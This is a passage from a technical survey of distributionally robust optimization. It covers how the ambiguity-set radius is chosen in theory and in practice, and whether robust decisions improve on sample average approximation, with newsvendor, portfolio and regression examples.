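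When the loss takes only two values, Chernoff's bound limits the failure probability to e^(−rN) at every N, so a radius of 0.030 guarantees 95 per cent reliability for the wall. When the loss takes more values, the proven bounds that cover all losses at once multiply e^(−rN) by an extra factor. For k = 10 and r = 0.030, Agrawal's bound guarantees 95 per cent reliability once there are about 620 observations, while the method of types requires about 2,700.

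### Why a fixed rate prevents convergence

If r stays fixed, the ball never shrinks, and the builder again never settles on the cheaper method. When 10 per cent of days are wet and r = 0.03, the estimates remain at 102.7 for A and 96.9 for B.

Van Parys and colleagues considered only rules that depend on the observed shares and not on N itself. This left open whether a rule could keep the promise while becoming less cautious as N grows. Bennouna and Van Parys (2021), in *Learning and Decision-Making with Data*, prove that it cannot. They allow any promised failure probability e^(−a_N) for which a_N grows without limit, again for finitely many values, and find three cases:

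- If a_N grows faster than N, the best estimate is the worst possible loss. A distribution that gives every value positive probability can produce any sample with a probability that falls no faster than exponentially, so no sample is strong enough to rule it out.
- If a_N grows like rN, the likelihood set of radius r is still optimal, and the estimate generally stays above the true expected loss.
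- If a_N grows more slowly than N, the best estimate is m + √(2a_N·v/N), which converges to the true expected loss.

In large samples, the formula in the last case is the worst case over a chi-square ball of radius 2a_N/N. The chi-square divergence can replace relative entropy here because the ball shrinks.

Here, a rule is optimal if, in the limit, no competing rule that varies smoothly with the observed shares adds a smaller margin. This is a weaker sense of optimality than in the original result. Without the smoothness condition, a rule could have narrow dips between the shares that N observations can produce. The dips would make it look less cautious without changing its estimate for any real sample.

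The table shows the approximate margin for each promise, in standard deviations of the loss.

| Promised failure probability | N = 100 | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent at every N | 0.164 | 0.016 | 0.0016 |
| 1/N² | 0.429 | 0.061 | 0.0074 |
| e^(−√N) | 0.447 | 0.141 | 0.045 |
| e^(−0.03N) | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.245 |

### Parametric families and Markov data

The results so far assume independent observations with finitely many possible values. Sutter, Van Parys and Kuhn relax both assumptions in *A Pareto Dominance Principle for Data-Driven Optimization* (2020). They assume instead that P belongs to a family described by a few parameters, and that a statistic computed from the data satisfies a version of Sanov's theorem. The best rule then takes the worst case over all parameter values whose rate, evaluated at the observed statistic, is at most r.

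For normal data with a known standard deviation σ, the statistic is the sample mean m, and its rate under a true mean μ is (m − μ)²/(2σ²). The set therefore contains every μ within σ√(2r) of m. With σ = 20 and r = 0.03, that distance is 4.9.

In a Markov chain, the next state depends on the present one, so the relevant statistic is how often each transition between states occurs. Bennouna and Van Parys note that the extension covers Markov chains and autoregressive models, but only when the promised failure rate falls exponentially with the sample size. Its estimates therefore also keep a margin that does not shrink to zero as the sample grows.

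### Smoothing the ball for continuous data

Liu and colleagues note that, for continuous data on a bounded range, the likelihood set still meets the promised failure rate for one fixed decision with a continuous loss. It can fail to do so when the decision is chosen using the same data. They construct a problem with continuous losses and data uniform between −1 and 1 in which, for any r below ln 2, the certificate is too low with probability one.

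Every distribution in the likelihood set puts at least e^(−r) of its probability on the observed points. Suppose a decision's loss averages 0 under P and never exceeds 1, but is close to −1 at every observation. Its worst-case expected loss is then at most about 1 − 2e^(−r), which is below the true expected loss of 0 when r is less than ln 2. If the losses oscillate fast enough across a large family of decisions, almost every sample has such a decision.

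Liu and colleagues correct the set by first letting the opponent move the data slightly. Their smoothed set contains every Q for which some distribution Q′ within Wasserstein distance ε of the sample satisfies D(Q′‖Q) ≤ r. For any ε > 0, the promised failure rate holds for all decisions at once, however complex the family of losses. This guarantee requires the data to lie in a bounded region and each loss to take the higher value at a jump.

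They also smooth with the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which lets all the mass move up to ε and a share ε of it move any distance. The probability that the estimate is too low for any decision is then at most

(8/ε)^C · e^(−rN),

where C is the number of balls of radius ε/2 that it takes to cover the range of the data. On an interval of length 1 with ε = 0.1, C is 10, so for N = 1,000 and β = 0.05 the radius is r = 0.047. In the five-dimensional unit cube, C is more than 600,000, and the bound is useless at any realistic sample size. The dimension of the data thus returns through C, even though the complexity of the losses plays no part.

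A smaller ε makes the estimate less cautious at a given r, and in the limit as ε goes to zero, no rule that meets the promised failure rate is less cautious. But if the unsmoothed set doesn't meet that rate, there is no best rule, because a smaller ε always gives another acceptable rule whose estimate is at least as low. Liu and colleagues warn that for complex families of losses, the certificate may become very sensitive to ε as ε shrinks.

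### When to ask for an exponential promise

A decision-maker with one sample of size N and one decision to make needs the failure probability at that N rather than its decay rate. The optimality theorems do not apply to a fixed β because they require a_N to grow. For a well-behaved loss, calibrating the radius at a fixed level gives a smaller margin than setting r = ln(1/β)/N. The larger radius is worth the extra caution when the loss depends on a rare event that the sample may have missed.

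Bennouna and Van Parys argue that the promised failure probability should fall as N grows when someone makes successive decisions while collecting data. At a fixed level of 5 per cent, about 50 of every thousand certificates are too low, however much data has been collected. If the failure probability falls like 1/N² and the decision-maker issues one certificate at each sample size, the expected number of failures stays finite, and the estimates still converge.

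A guarantee that the failure probability falls exponentially with the sample size N is stronger, but the decision-maker can reduce its permanent margin only by accepting a slower rate. Keeping the margin at 0.1 standard deviations requires r = 0.005. Ignoring polynomial factors, e^(−rN) then takes about 600 observations to fall to 5 per cent, compared with 100 at r = 0.030.

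## How is the radius chosen in practice?

Users rarely use a theoretical radius because it depends on constants they seldom know, and because it makes decisions too conservative, as Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn warn about their own formula. They usually try several candidate radii and use the data to pick the best one. The procedure for doing this depends on whether the user wants the decision with the lowest true expected loss or the lowest certificate that is still reliable.

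### Holdout and cross-validation

The holdout method looks for the radius with the best out-of-sample performance:

1. Divide the N observations into a training set and a validation set, for example 80 and 20 per cent of the data.
2. Solve the robust problem on the training set once for each candidate radius.
3. Compute the average loss of each resulting decision on the validation set.
4. Keep the radius with the lowest average, together with its decision and certificate.

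With the holdout method, the final decision uses only the training set, which is wasteful when data are scarce. In k-fold cross-validation, the user divides the data into k parts and runs the holdout method k times, each time with a different part as the validation set. The user then averages the k chosen radii and solves the problem once more on all N observations. This takes about k times as much computation as the holdout method. The averaged radius is suited to a slightly smaller sample than the full N observations. If the best radius shrinks like 1/√N, five-fold cross-validation makes it about 12 per cent too large.

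Both methods compare decisions, so they cannot choose a radius when the radius does not affect the decision. In the newsvendor problem with a type-1 ball and no limits on demand, every radius gives the same order quantity. All candidates therefore have the same validation score, although their certificates differ.

### The bootstrap

To aim for reliability instead, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use the bootstrap, which imitates repeated sampling by drawing new samples from the observed one:

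1. Draw N observations from the sample with replacement. In a large sample, about 37 per cent of the original observations do not appear in this resample, and they form its validation set.
2. For each candidate radius, solve the robust problem on the resample. Record the certificate and the decision's average loss on the validation set.
3. Repeat this for k resamples. Find the smallest radius at which the certificate is at least as high as the validation average in a share 1 − β of them.
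4. Solve the problem on the original sample with that radius.

With 50 resamples and a reliability target of 90 per cent, the certificate must be at least as high as the loss in at least 45 of the resamples. This procedure also works for the newsvendor problem, because it compares certificates with losses instead of comparing decisions with each other.

### The portfolio experiment

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn tested these procedures on a simulated market with ten assets. Each asset's return is the sum of a market factor common to all assets and a factor specific to that asset, both normally distributed. The expected return rises from 3 per cent for the first asset to 30 per cent for the tenth, and the risk rises with it. The investor cannot sell short and minimizes the average loss plus ten times the average of the worst 20 per cent of losses. Because they had chosen the true distribution,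 Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn could calculate each portfolio's true performance. They first varied the radius for samples of 30, 300 and 3,000 observations, with 200 simulated samples of each size.

Distance here is the sum of the absolute changes in the returns. Because the objective puts heavy weight on the worst losses, it can change up to 1 + 10/0.2 = 51 times as fast as the portfolio's loss, so the robust penalty is 51ε times the largest portfolio weight. At ε = 0.01, the penalty is 0.51 for a portfolio with everything in one asset and 0.051 for one split equally among ten. In the experiment, the average portfolio moved towards equal weights as the radius grew, as the theory predicts.

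The portfolios' true performance improved as the radius rose from zero to a critical value, then worsened. Reliability rose with the radius throughout, climbing sharply near the same critical value and then levelling off close to 100 per cent. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn saw this pattern in all their simulations but could not prove that it holds in general. If it did, a user could take a reliability close to 100 per cent as a sign that a larger radius would only make the decision worse.

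The next experiments used the data to choose the radius from 28 candidates between 0 and 0.9. Compared with an 80/20 holdout, five-fold cross-validation gave slightly better portfolios and considerably higher certificates and reliability. But choosing the radius for performance can reduce reliability, and this remained true when the experimenters used the true distribution to find the best radius for each sample.

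With the bootstrap, 50 resamples and targets of 90 and 75 per cent, reliability was noticeably above both targets. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn suspect that the radii are biased because the resamples are not independent. Another possible cause is that the procedure allows for too much sampling error. For one fixed decision, the average loss on a resample has about twice the variance of the average on the original sample, and the average on the small validation set has about 2.7 times that variance. The procedure therefore allows for an error about √4.7 ≈ 2.2 times as large as the error in the original sample's average. If the penalty is proportional to the radius, a target of 90 per cent then gives a reliability of about 99.7 per cent, and a target of 75 per cent gives about 93. This cannot be the whole explanation, because reliability came close to the target when the experimenters used a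 variant of the same bootstrap to add a constant margin to the sample average approximation.

All the radii, whether chosen for performance or for reliability, shrank roughly like N^(−1/2). With 100 times as much data, the radius falls by a factor of 10 at that rate, but by a factor of only 1.6 at the rate N^(−1/10) that coverage requires for ten assets. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn conclude that the coverage rate is too pessimistic in practice. They think N^(−1/2) is likely the best possible rate, because the sample average of even a single decision's loss has an error of that order by the central limit theorem.

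### What happens to the guarantee

None of these procedures comes with a proof that the certificate is reliable. The simple coverage proof assumes a radius fixed in advance. If the radius depends on the data, the proof needs a stronger condition, which *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* states as a theorem. With probability at least 1 − β, the chosen radius must be at least as large as the distance between P and the same sample used to choose it. Tuning does not ensure this, and it may select a small radius precisely when the sample is misleading.

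For example, if the flood wall fails on 1 per cent of days, a 100-day record may contain no failures. Every resample and validation set drawn from that record then contains none either, so the bootstrap selects a radius of zero and certifies that the wall never fails, whatever target the user sets.

Sample splitting, which keeps some of the data out of the tuning, restores a guarantee. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1 and there are 1,000 observations. The user chooses the radius and the decision on 800 of them, possibly with cross-validation, and then computes the decision's average loss on the other 200. Because those 200 played no part in the choice, Hoeffding's inequality applies as it would to a decision fixed in advance. With probability at least 95 per cent, the true expected loss exceeds this average by at most √(ln(20)/400) ≈ 0.087.

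The validation score from an ordinary holdout does not have this guarantee, because the user picked the radius for its low score on the same data. The optimizer's curse therefore applies to the choice of radius too. Dividing the failure probability among the 28 candidate radii corrects for it and raises the margin to 0.126.

Another solution uses all the data and two radii. The user chooses the decision with a small, tuned radius, then computes that decision's worst-case loss over a larger ball with guaranteed coverage. If the larger ball contains the true distribution, the worst-case loss over it is an upper bound on the true expected loss for every decision, so it is a valid certificate for the chosen one. This bound may be very high, but the larger radius does not affect which decision is chosen.

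### Three radii side by side

Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*, compared the radius that users can find with the ones they would like to know. Quantile regression predicts a chosen quantile of an outcome, such as the level that demand stays below 90 per cent of the time, from a list of inputs. In simulations with a type-2 ball, 100 trials at each sample size and between 10 and 10,000 observations, Zhang and colleagues recorded three radii:

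- the radius chosen by five-fold cross-validation, averaged over the trials;
- the radius with the lowest loss on 10,000 new observations, also averaged;
- the smallest radius at which the certificate was high enough in at least 95 per cent of trials.

All three fell roughly as N^(−1/2). Only the first is available to a user, since the other two require new data from the true distribution.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a radius of almost this order makes the certificate reliable at any N, but the constants are far too large to use. For the 90 per cent quantile with 30 inputs, the formula gives a radius above 180 at N = 10,000, while no candidate radius in their experiment exceeded 2. The theorem supports the rate at which the radius should shrink, but users still need the data to set its size.

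The type of ball also affects tuning. Suppose a seller loses 4 on each unit of unmet demand and 1 on each unsold unit, so that the best order is the 80 per cent quantile of demand. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, the robust order with a type-2 ball and no limits on demand is the sample quantile plus 0.75ε, where ε is the radius. Cross-validation can therefore compare different orders as the radius changes, which it cannot do with a type-1 ball.

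### Tuning when there are as many inputs as observations

Cross-validation becomes slow when a regression has thousands of inputs, because the user has to refit the model for every candidate radius and fold. Aolaritei, Shafiee and Dörfler (2022), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation in High Dimensions*, show how to predict the effect of the radius without fitting the model. They study linear regression in which the opponent can move the inputs but not the outcomes, and let d and N grow together at a fixed ratio. They assume that the inputs are independent normal variables and that the radius shrinks like 1/√N.

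In this setting, the average squared error of the estimated coefficients converges to a fixed number, which Aolaritei and colleagues find with the convex Gaussian minimax theorem. The theorem replaces the large random matrix of inputs with two random vectors whose lengths are almost constant in high dimensions. This leaves an optimization problem with at most four scalar variables, which the user can solve for a range of radii to find the one with the lowest error. For type-2 balls and losses other than the squared loss, the result requires the radius to be below a certain limit.

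For squared loss, the best radius can be worked out by hand in one case. Suppose there are as many inputs as observations, each input vector has an average squared length of 1, and the true coefficients and the noise both have an average square of 1. With Euclidean distance, the robust solutions are the same as those of ridge regression, which penalizes the squared length of the coefficient vector and whose best penalty is known. That penalty corresponds to a type-2 radius of about 0.79/√N, or 0.035 for 500 observations, and gives an average squared error of 0.62 per coefficient. If the noise variance is four times as large, the best radius rises only to 0.91/√N.

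To solve the small problem, the user must know or estimate the distribution of the noise and the average size of the true coefficients. In simulations, the predictions were accurate from about 500 inputs and observations, even when the inputs were not normally distributed. The method minimizes the error of the estimated coefficients but does not make the certificate reliable.

### Conformal prediction

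Several papers from 2026 borrow from conformal prediction, a method for bounding a new value without assuming a particular distribution. Suppose a user has K earlier scores and a new score is exchangeable with them, meaning that every order of the K + 1 scores is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank, so it exceeds the j-th smallest earlier score with probability at most 1 − j/(K + 1). With 99 earlier scores, the 95th smallest is an upper bound on the new score that holds with probability at least 95 per cent.

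*Learning the Center and Radius* applies this to the radius. A model first predicts a radius from features of the data set, such as its size and volatility. The user then needs a collection of similar problems for calibration, each with its own sample. For each problem, the score can be the amount by which the distance between the true distribution P and the centre of the ball exceeds the predicted radius. Adding the conformal bound on this score to the radius predicted for a new problem gives a ball that contains P with the guaranteed probability.

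This proof holds for a finite number of calibration problems, but only if they are exchangeable with the new one and the user did not train the model on them. The probability is an average over problems, so the guarantee may fail more often for some kinds of problem than for others. To compute the scores, the user must know the true distribution in every calibration problem, which is usually possible only in simulations. In the paper's experiments, the calibrated sets were reliable in controlled settings, but they did not consistently have smaller radii or lead to better decisions.

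The user can also calibrate the certificate instead of the ball. The score is then the smallest radius at and above which the certificate is at least the chosen decision's true expected loss. The conformal bound guarantees reliability without requiring the ball to contain P. The bootstrap is similar but uses resamples in place of separate problems. The resamples come from the observed sample rather than P, so they are not exchangeable with the original problem, and the conformal proof does not apply.

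Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compare the two methods on the task of finding a threshold that a new value will stay below with a given probability. Conformal prediction uses a higher-ranked observation, whereas the robust method adds a margin to the sample quantile. Suppose there are 100 past demands and the target probability is 90 per cent. The robust method uses the 90th smallest demand plus a radius. Conformal prediction uses the 91st smallest, which bounds the next demand with probability at least 90 per cent, averaged over samples. For at least 95 per cent of samples to give a bound that holds with probability at least 90 per cent, it needs the 96th smallest.

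Both methods can provide the second kind of guarantee, but a certified radius, unlike the conformal rank, depends on properties of P that the user does not know. However, a conformal bound can be much too high if the highest observations are far apart. Long and colleagues note that a well-chosen radius may avoid this problem. The robust bound also holds for every distribution in the ball.

A bound on the next value does not by itself bound an expected loss. To bound the loss, *Conformal-DRO* (2026) builds an ambiguity set directly from conformal prediction regions, without a ball or a radius. Suppose a region misses the next outcome with probability at most 5 per cent. The true distribution may differ from case to case, but on average it puts at most 5 per cent of its probability outside the region. By Markov's inequality, it puts more than half outside in at most 10 per cent of cases. The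 ambiguity set contains the distributions that satisfy a limit of this kind, combined over several regions, and it keeps a coverage guarantee. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) calibrates a set of possible values around a single forecast and leaves the extension to sets of distributions open.

### Radii that change with conditions

A fixed radius may be too small in turbulent times and too large in calm ones. In *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Guo (2026) trained a neural network to predict the centre and radius of a Wasserstein ball from recent market data. The training objective targets a radius that exceeds the forecast error 90 per cent of the time, and penalizes large radii and poor investment results.

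Guo tested the method on the shares of 20 large American companies over 515 held-back trading days. The learned radius averaged 24.3, compared with 35.4 for a fixed radius around the same forecasts. Annual returns were similar, at 26.3 and 27.5 per cent. But the learned radius exceeded the forecast error on only 76 per cent of days, not 90. Guo explains that the training gives up some of this coverage for better performance and a smaller radius, and suggests a conformal adjustment for users who need strict coverage. Without the calibration term in the training objective, coverage fell to zero and the portfolio lost money.

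The paper does not prove that the ball covers the true distribution. Even if the forecast error were below the radius on 90 per cent of days, that would not prove coverage, because the error measures how far one day's returns are from the forecast, not how far the true distribution is from the centre of the ball.

In *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026) use held-out data to change the shape of the set as well as its size. For each held-out outcome, they compute the probability the forecast gave to values at or below it. If the forecasts are right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If 30 per cent of outcomes fall below the forecast's 10 per cent quantile, they correct the forecast by moving its 30 per cent quantile down to that level. They apply the same correction to every distribution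 in the ball.

Zhou and colleagues prove that a valid radius exists and shrinks as the estimate of the correction improves. The proof covers a single outcome on a bounded range and assumes the calibration data are independent of the data used to fit the forecasting model. It also requires a bound on the error in the estimated correction, so they do not claim the distribution-free validity of conformal prediction.

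### Choosing a trade-off or an acceptable cost

A user can also choose the radius by examining its effect on the decision. In 2021, Jun-ya Gotoh, Michael Kim and Andrew Lim proposed plotting the mean of the out-of-sample result against its variance for a range of radii, using the bootstrap to estimate both. The method is for divergence-based problems, where a little robustness lowers the variance much more than it worsens the mean, because the mean is nearly flat around its optimum. Suppose moving the decision by t from the sample optimum raises the mean loss from 100 to 100 + t² and lowers the variance from 400 to 400 − 40t. Increasing t from 0 to 0.5 lowers the variance by 20 and raises the mean by 0.25. Increasing t from 1.5 to 2 lowers the variance by the same amount but raises the mean by 1.75.

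The user picks the point on this curve beyond which reducing the variance further would worsen the mean too much. Gotoh, Kim and Lim found that setting the radius from a fixed 90 per cent confidence level could be very conservative, while choosing it only for the best mean often gave too little robustness. Choosing the radius from the curve does not guarantee a reliability level.

Robust satisficing replaces the radius with a cost τ that the user is willing to accept. Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, study the version based on the type-1 Wasserstein distance. It chooses the decision x with the smallest k ≥ 0 such that

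E_Q[ℓ(x, ξ)] ≤ τ + k · W(Q, P_N) for every distribution Q.

The expected loss may exceed τ under some distributions, but by at most k per unit of distance from the sample. If the loss is convex and the data can take any value, k is the steepness of the loss, so the method finds the decision with the least steep loss among those whose average loss on the sample is at most τ.

The earlier investor's two assets have average returns of 8 and 6 per cent, and the steepness is the larger portfolio weight. If the investor asks for an average return of 7.5 per cent, robust satisficing puts 75 per cent in the better asset and 25 per cent in the other. Under a distribution 2 percentage points away from the sample, the expected return is then at least 7.5 − 0.75 × 2 = 6 per cent. A small change in the target changes the portfolio only slightly, whereas a small change in the radius ε around 2 percentage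 points can move the investor from the better asset alone to an equal split. Li and colleagues also found in their experiments that robust satisficing was less sensitive to its parameter than the robust problem was to the radius.

They set τ to 1 + t times the lowest sample average, where t is a tolerance rate such as 5 per cent. If the sample is within distance r of P with probability 1 − β, then with at least that probability

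τ/(1 + t) − Lr ≤ J* ≤ true expected loss of the decision ≤ τ + kr,

where L is the largest steepness of any decision's loss and J* is again the lowest true expected loss. The user may choose τ after looking at the data, because the upper bound holds for every τ at once whenever the sample is within distance r of P.

But r is the coverage radius, so these bounds still shrink slowly in high dimensions, a problem that Li and colleagues leave to future research. If the tolerance t stays at 5 per cent as the data accumulate, the bounds only show that the decision's expected loss ends up between J* and 1.05 J*. The user has to reduce t to be sure of reaching the optimum.

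## Does the robust decision beat the plain sample average?

A robust method can give a more reliable forecast, a better decision, or both. The earlier seller buys at 1 and sells at 5, with demand uniform between 0 and 100. The best order, 80, has an expected profit of 160, but the seller has only 100 past demands. A formula in Lam and Wang's *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization* (2026) implies that the order with the highest average profit on the sample earns, on average, about 0.4 less than the best order. The seller's profit forecast is the average profit on the sample, which has a standard error of about 13, so the forecast needs far more correction than the order does.

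The shortfall of 0.4 is the order's regret, the amount by which a decision's true expected loss exceeds the lowest possible expected loss. A certificate can be reliable no matter how large the regret is.

### Lam's impossibility theorem

Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, proved that in large samples no robust or regularizing penalty improves on the regret of the sample average approximation. The result holds for any rule that shrinks the penalty to zero as N grows. It has three main conditions:

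- The true expected loss is smooth and curves upwards around the best decision x*.
- The number of decision variables stays fixed as N grows.
- Small changes in the data or the penalty change the decision roughly in proportion.

Regret varies from sample to sample, so Lam compares its whole distribution under each method, using second-order stochastic dominance. One method is at least as good as another in this sense if its average u(regret) is no higher for every nondecreasing convex function u. Anyone who dislikes regret, and minds each extra unit at least as much as the one before, then has no reason to prefer the other method. The condition applies to both average regret and average squared regret.

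With a single decision variable, the proof is short. Near x*, the regret is about (H/2) times the squared error in the decision, where H is the curvature of the expected loss. The sampling error in the decision is about Y/√N, where Y is normal with mean zero. If the penalty shifts the decision by b/√N, then N times the regret is

(H/2)(Y + b)² = (H/2)Y² + (H/2)b² + H·b·Y.

The first term is the regret of the plain decision, and the second is a fixed loss. The third averages zero even when the first is known, because Y and −Y are equally likely and have the same square. It therefore adds risk without lowering the average.

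For the seller, a chi-square ball with the one-sided 95 per cent radius, 2.71/N, lowers the order by about 4 units, because a smaller order makes profit less variable. This reduction is about the same size as the standard deviation of the order's sampling error, 4 units, so the expected regret doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. The chance of a regret above 1.6 rises from about 5 to 16 per cent. In return, the reliability of the certificate rises from about 50 to 95 per cent.

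### How fast the penalty shrinks

The effect of a penalty depends on how its size compares with the sampling error, which is of order N^(−1/2). Blanchet and Shapiro (2023) distinguish three cases in *Statistical Limit Theorems in Distributionally Robust Optimization*. A penalty that shrinks faster than N^(−1/2) has no effect in the limit on either the decision or the certificate. One that shrinks at that rate shifts both by an amount comparable to the sampling error. One that shrinks more slowly outweighs the sampling error.

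The table applies this to the seller. All three radii start at 0.0271 for 100 observations. The penalty of a chi-square ball is proportional to the square root of its radius, so the critical rate for the radius is 1/N. The middle columns show the extra expected regret as an approximate percentage of the plain order's regret.

| Chi-square radius shrinks like | N = 100 | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 | Reliability in the limit |
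|---|---|---|---|---|
| N^(−3/2) | 100 | 10 | 1 | 50 per cent |
| 1/N | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 per cent |
| N^(−1/2) | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 per cent |

In this problem, a radius that makes the certificate reliable also makes the order worse. Blanchet and Shapiro warn that a radius chosen for coverage typically falls in the slowest regime, and they recommend such a radius only when future conditions may differ from the data by more than sampling error. The Wasserstein coverage radius falls in that regime in three or more dimensions, where it shrinks like N^(−1/d), more slowly than the critical rate of N^(−1/2). The chi-square coverage radius for a fixed number k of possible values does not, because it shrinks like 1/N.

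### Problems where robustness changes nothing

In the newsvendor example, a type-1 Wasserstein ball with no limits on demand adds the same penalty, 5ε, to every order. A radius of 4.3 therefore raises the certificate by 21.5, or 1.645 standard errors, but doesn't change the chosen order. Similarly, when estimating a mean under squared loss, a type-2 ball raises the root mean squared error of every candidate estimate by ε, so the sample mean remains the best choice at any radius.

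In classification, using a divergence ball can also leave the decision unchanged. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the opponent can raise the expected loss only by moving weight from correctly classified observations to misclassified ones. The worst case then depends only on the share of errors in the sample, and never falls as that share rises. With a chi-square radius of 0.1, error rates of 10 and 12 per cent become worst cases of 19.5 and 22.3 per cent, so the classifier with fewer errors is still chosen. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) concludes that this kind of robust training produces a classifier that just fits the training distribution, although the training was meant to prepare it for a different one.

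When the penalty does change the decision, the direction of the change can depend on how the analyst writes the loss. Suppose the seller minimizes a cost of 4 per unit of unmet demand and 1 per unsold unit, instead of maximizing profit. The two losses differ only by four times the demand, which the order cannot affect, so the best order is the same. Yet with a type-2 ball and no limits on demand, the robust order is 0.75ε above the sample-optimal order when the seller minimizes cost and about 0.56ε below it when the seller maximizes profit.

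### What small samples allow

Lam's theorem allows gains over the plain decision that vanish faster than the regret itself. One source is bias in the plain decision. With four observations, the seller's sample-optimal order is the largest past demand, which averages 80. With six, it is the second largest, which averages only 71.4. The two extra observations therefore raise the expected regret from 6.7 to 8.2. *How Big Should Your Data Really Be?* (2021) derives the exact worst-case performance of the sample average approximation for newsvendor problems at every sample size. It finds that the method is suboptimal and sometimes effectively destroys information. With six observations, raising the order by 8.6 units would lower the expected regret to 6.4. A small type-2 ball raises the order if the seller minimizes cost, but lowers it if the seller maximizes profit.

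Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021), in *A data-driven approach to beating SAA out-of-sample* (SAA is sample average approximation), consider both robust optimization, in which an imagined opponent changes the weights on the data, and an optimistic counterpart, in which an imagined ally does. For smooth problems, they prove that, outside a special case, either a little robustness or a little optimism improves the expected result at a finite N. The best adjustment is of order 1/N and the gain is of order 1/N², while the regret is of order 1/N. This is consistent with Lam's theorem, which concerns the limit.

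Their test is an inventory problem with a purchase cost of 9, a price of 10 and 30 past demands. Over 5,000 simulated data sets, no robust order beat the plain sample-average order, which earned 189 on average, while the best optimistic adjustment earned 193. The 193 must include some simulation error, because even the best order under the true distribution, 250 units, earns only about 191. Optimism plausibly helps here, though, since the plain order is too low on average and robustness lowers it further. But a user must choose between robustness and optimism from the data, and the bootstrap chose correctly in 88 per cent of data sets with 30 observations and in only 49 per cent with 15. Optimism also makes the result more sensitive to errors in the distribution.

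*A Distributionally Robust Optimization Approach to Quick Response Models under Demand Uncertainty* (2025) reports evidence for robustness in another retail problem. At every sample size tested, a Wasserstein model earned more on average over 50 trials than the sample average approximation. A more conservative model based on the mean absolute deviation of demand earned the most in small samples but fell behind in large ones.

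### Why bias can pay when variance is large

The other source of gains is variance. Suppose an unbiased estimate has variance V, and the analyst moves it a fraction s of the way towards a fixed value at distance D from the truth. Its mean squared error becomes

(1 − s)²V + s²D².

The first term falls and the second rises. The best fraction is s = V/(V + D²), which lowers the error from V to V·D²/(V + D²). For data with a standard deviation of 20 and a fixed value 10 away from the truth, the gain depends on the sample size as follows.

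| Observations | Error of the sample mean | Best fraction s | Error after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.038 | 3.85 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 0.03998 |

The gain is V²/(V + D²), so it shrinks like 1/N², the same order Gotoh and colleagues found. The analyst does not know D, and a bad guess can give a larger error than the sample mean. If D is 20, moving halfway to the fixed value with four observations gives an error of 125, compared with 100 for the sample mean.

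A robust portfolio can work this way because a larger radius can pull it towards an equal split, which does not depend on the data. This is a plausible reason for the improvement at small radii in Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's portfolio experiment.

### Many unknowns

When the number of unknowns grows with N, the total variance does not have to shrink to zero, and neither does the gain from the robust decision. In Blanchet, Kang and Murthy's simulations with 300 inputs and 350 observations, the square-root Lasso's average squared error on new data was 122.6, against a minimum of 100. For normally distributed inputs, ordinary least squares would average 100 · (1 + 300/49), or about 712. Only three inputs mattered, so the Lasso's bias toward zero coefficients suited the problem. Lam lists such high-dimensional problems among the cases the theorem does not cover.

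How much a robust decision gains over the sample average still depends on the true distribution. In *Geometry, Local Minimax Risk, and the Limits of Sample Average Approximation*, Yang and Yuan (2026) study linear problems, such as choosing portfolio weights to maximize expected return. For normal data, they compare methods by their highest expected regret over all possible mean returns. Their bounds show that this regret for the sample average approximation is at most 6.8 times the lowest that any method can achieve, for every N and dimension. A method can therefore improve on the sample average by a larger factor only for some mean returns, in exchange for higher regret at others.

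Yang and Yuan also find that the sample average approximation can converge too slowly when a small change in the mean returns hardly moves the best decision and the data have heavier tails than the normal distribution. The method's highest expected regret over distributions close to a given one can then be of order 1/N, even though 1/N² is achievable. Their remedy is to truncate extreme observations before averaging, which requires no ambiguity set.

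### Extra knowledge and unequal risks

A lasting improvement is also possible in ordinary dimensions if the analyst knows more about P. The sample median minimizes the average absolute error, but for normal data its variance in large samples is about 1.57 times that of the sample mean. In a chi-square ball with a radius of about 0.57, the worst-case weights are proportional to the absolute errors, so the robust estimate is nearly the sample mean. Its expected regret is 36 per cent lower than the median's, however large N is.

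This doesn't contradict Lam's theorem, because the radius stays fixed. A fixed radius normally leaves a permanent bias, but not here, because the distribution is symmetric and its mean and median coincide. Lam and Wang prove that, under their regularity conditions, improvements of this kind generally require correct side information and an adjustment that does not shrink to zero. For linear regression with normal noise, they find that a chi-square method can improve on least absolute deviations but not on least squares. With Laplace noise, which has heavier tails, the reverse holds. Improving on least squares then requires the optimistic version, because the robust version gives outliers more weight.

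Penalizing variance can also help when the options have very different risks. Suppose one supplier always costs 100, while another's costs have a standard deviation of 20, with 100 deliveries on record. The robust buyer adds 1.645 standard errors, or 3.3, to the second supplier's average cost.

| True average cost of the uncertain supplier | Expected regret, plain choice | Expected regret, robust choice |
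|---|---|---|
| 102 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| 98 | 0.32 | 1.48 |

The robust choice is much better when the steady supplier is the cheaper one and much worse otherwise. Lam cites Duchi and Namkoong for examples of the first case, where the chi-square penalty makes regret shrink at a rate of 1/N instead of 1/√N.

### Constraints that must hold

Regret is also the wrong measure when a decision must satisfy a constraint that depends on P. Lam extends the theorem to constrained problems, but only for constraints the decision-maker knows exactly.

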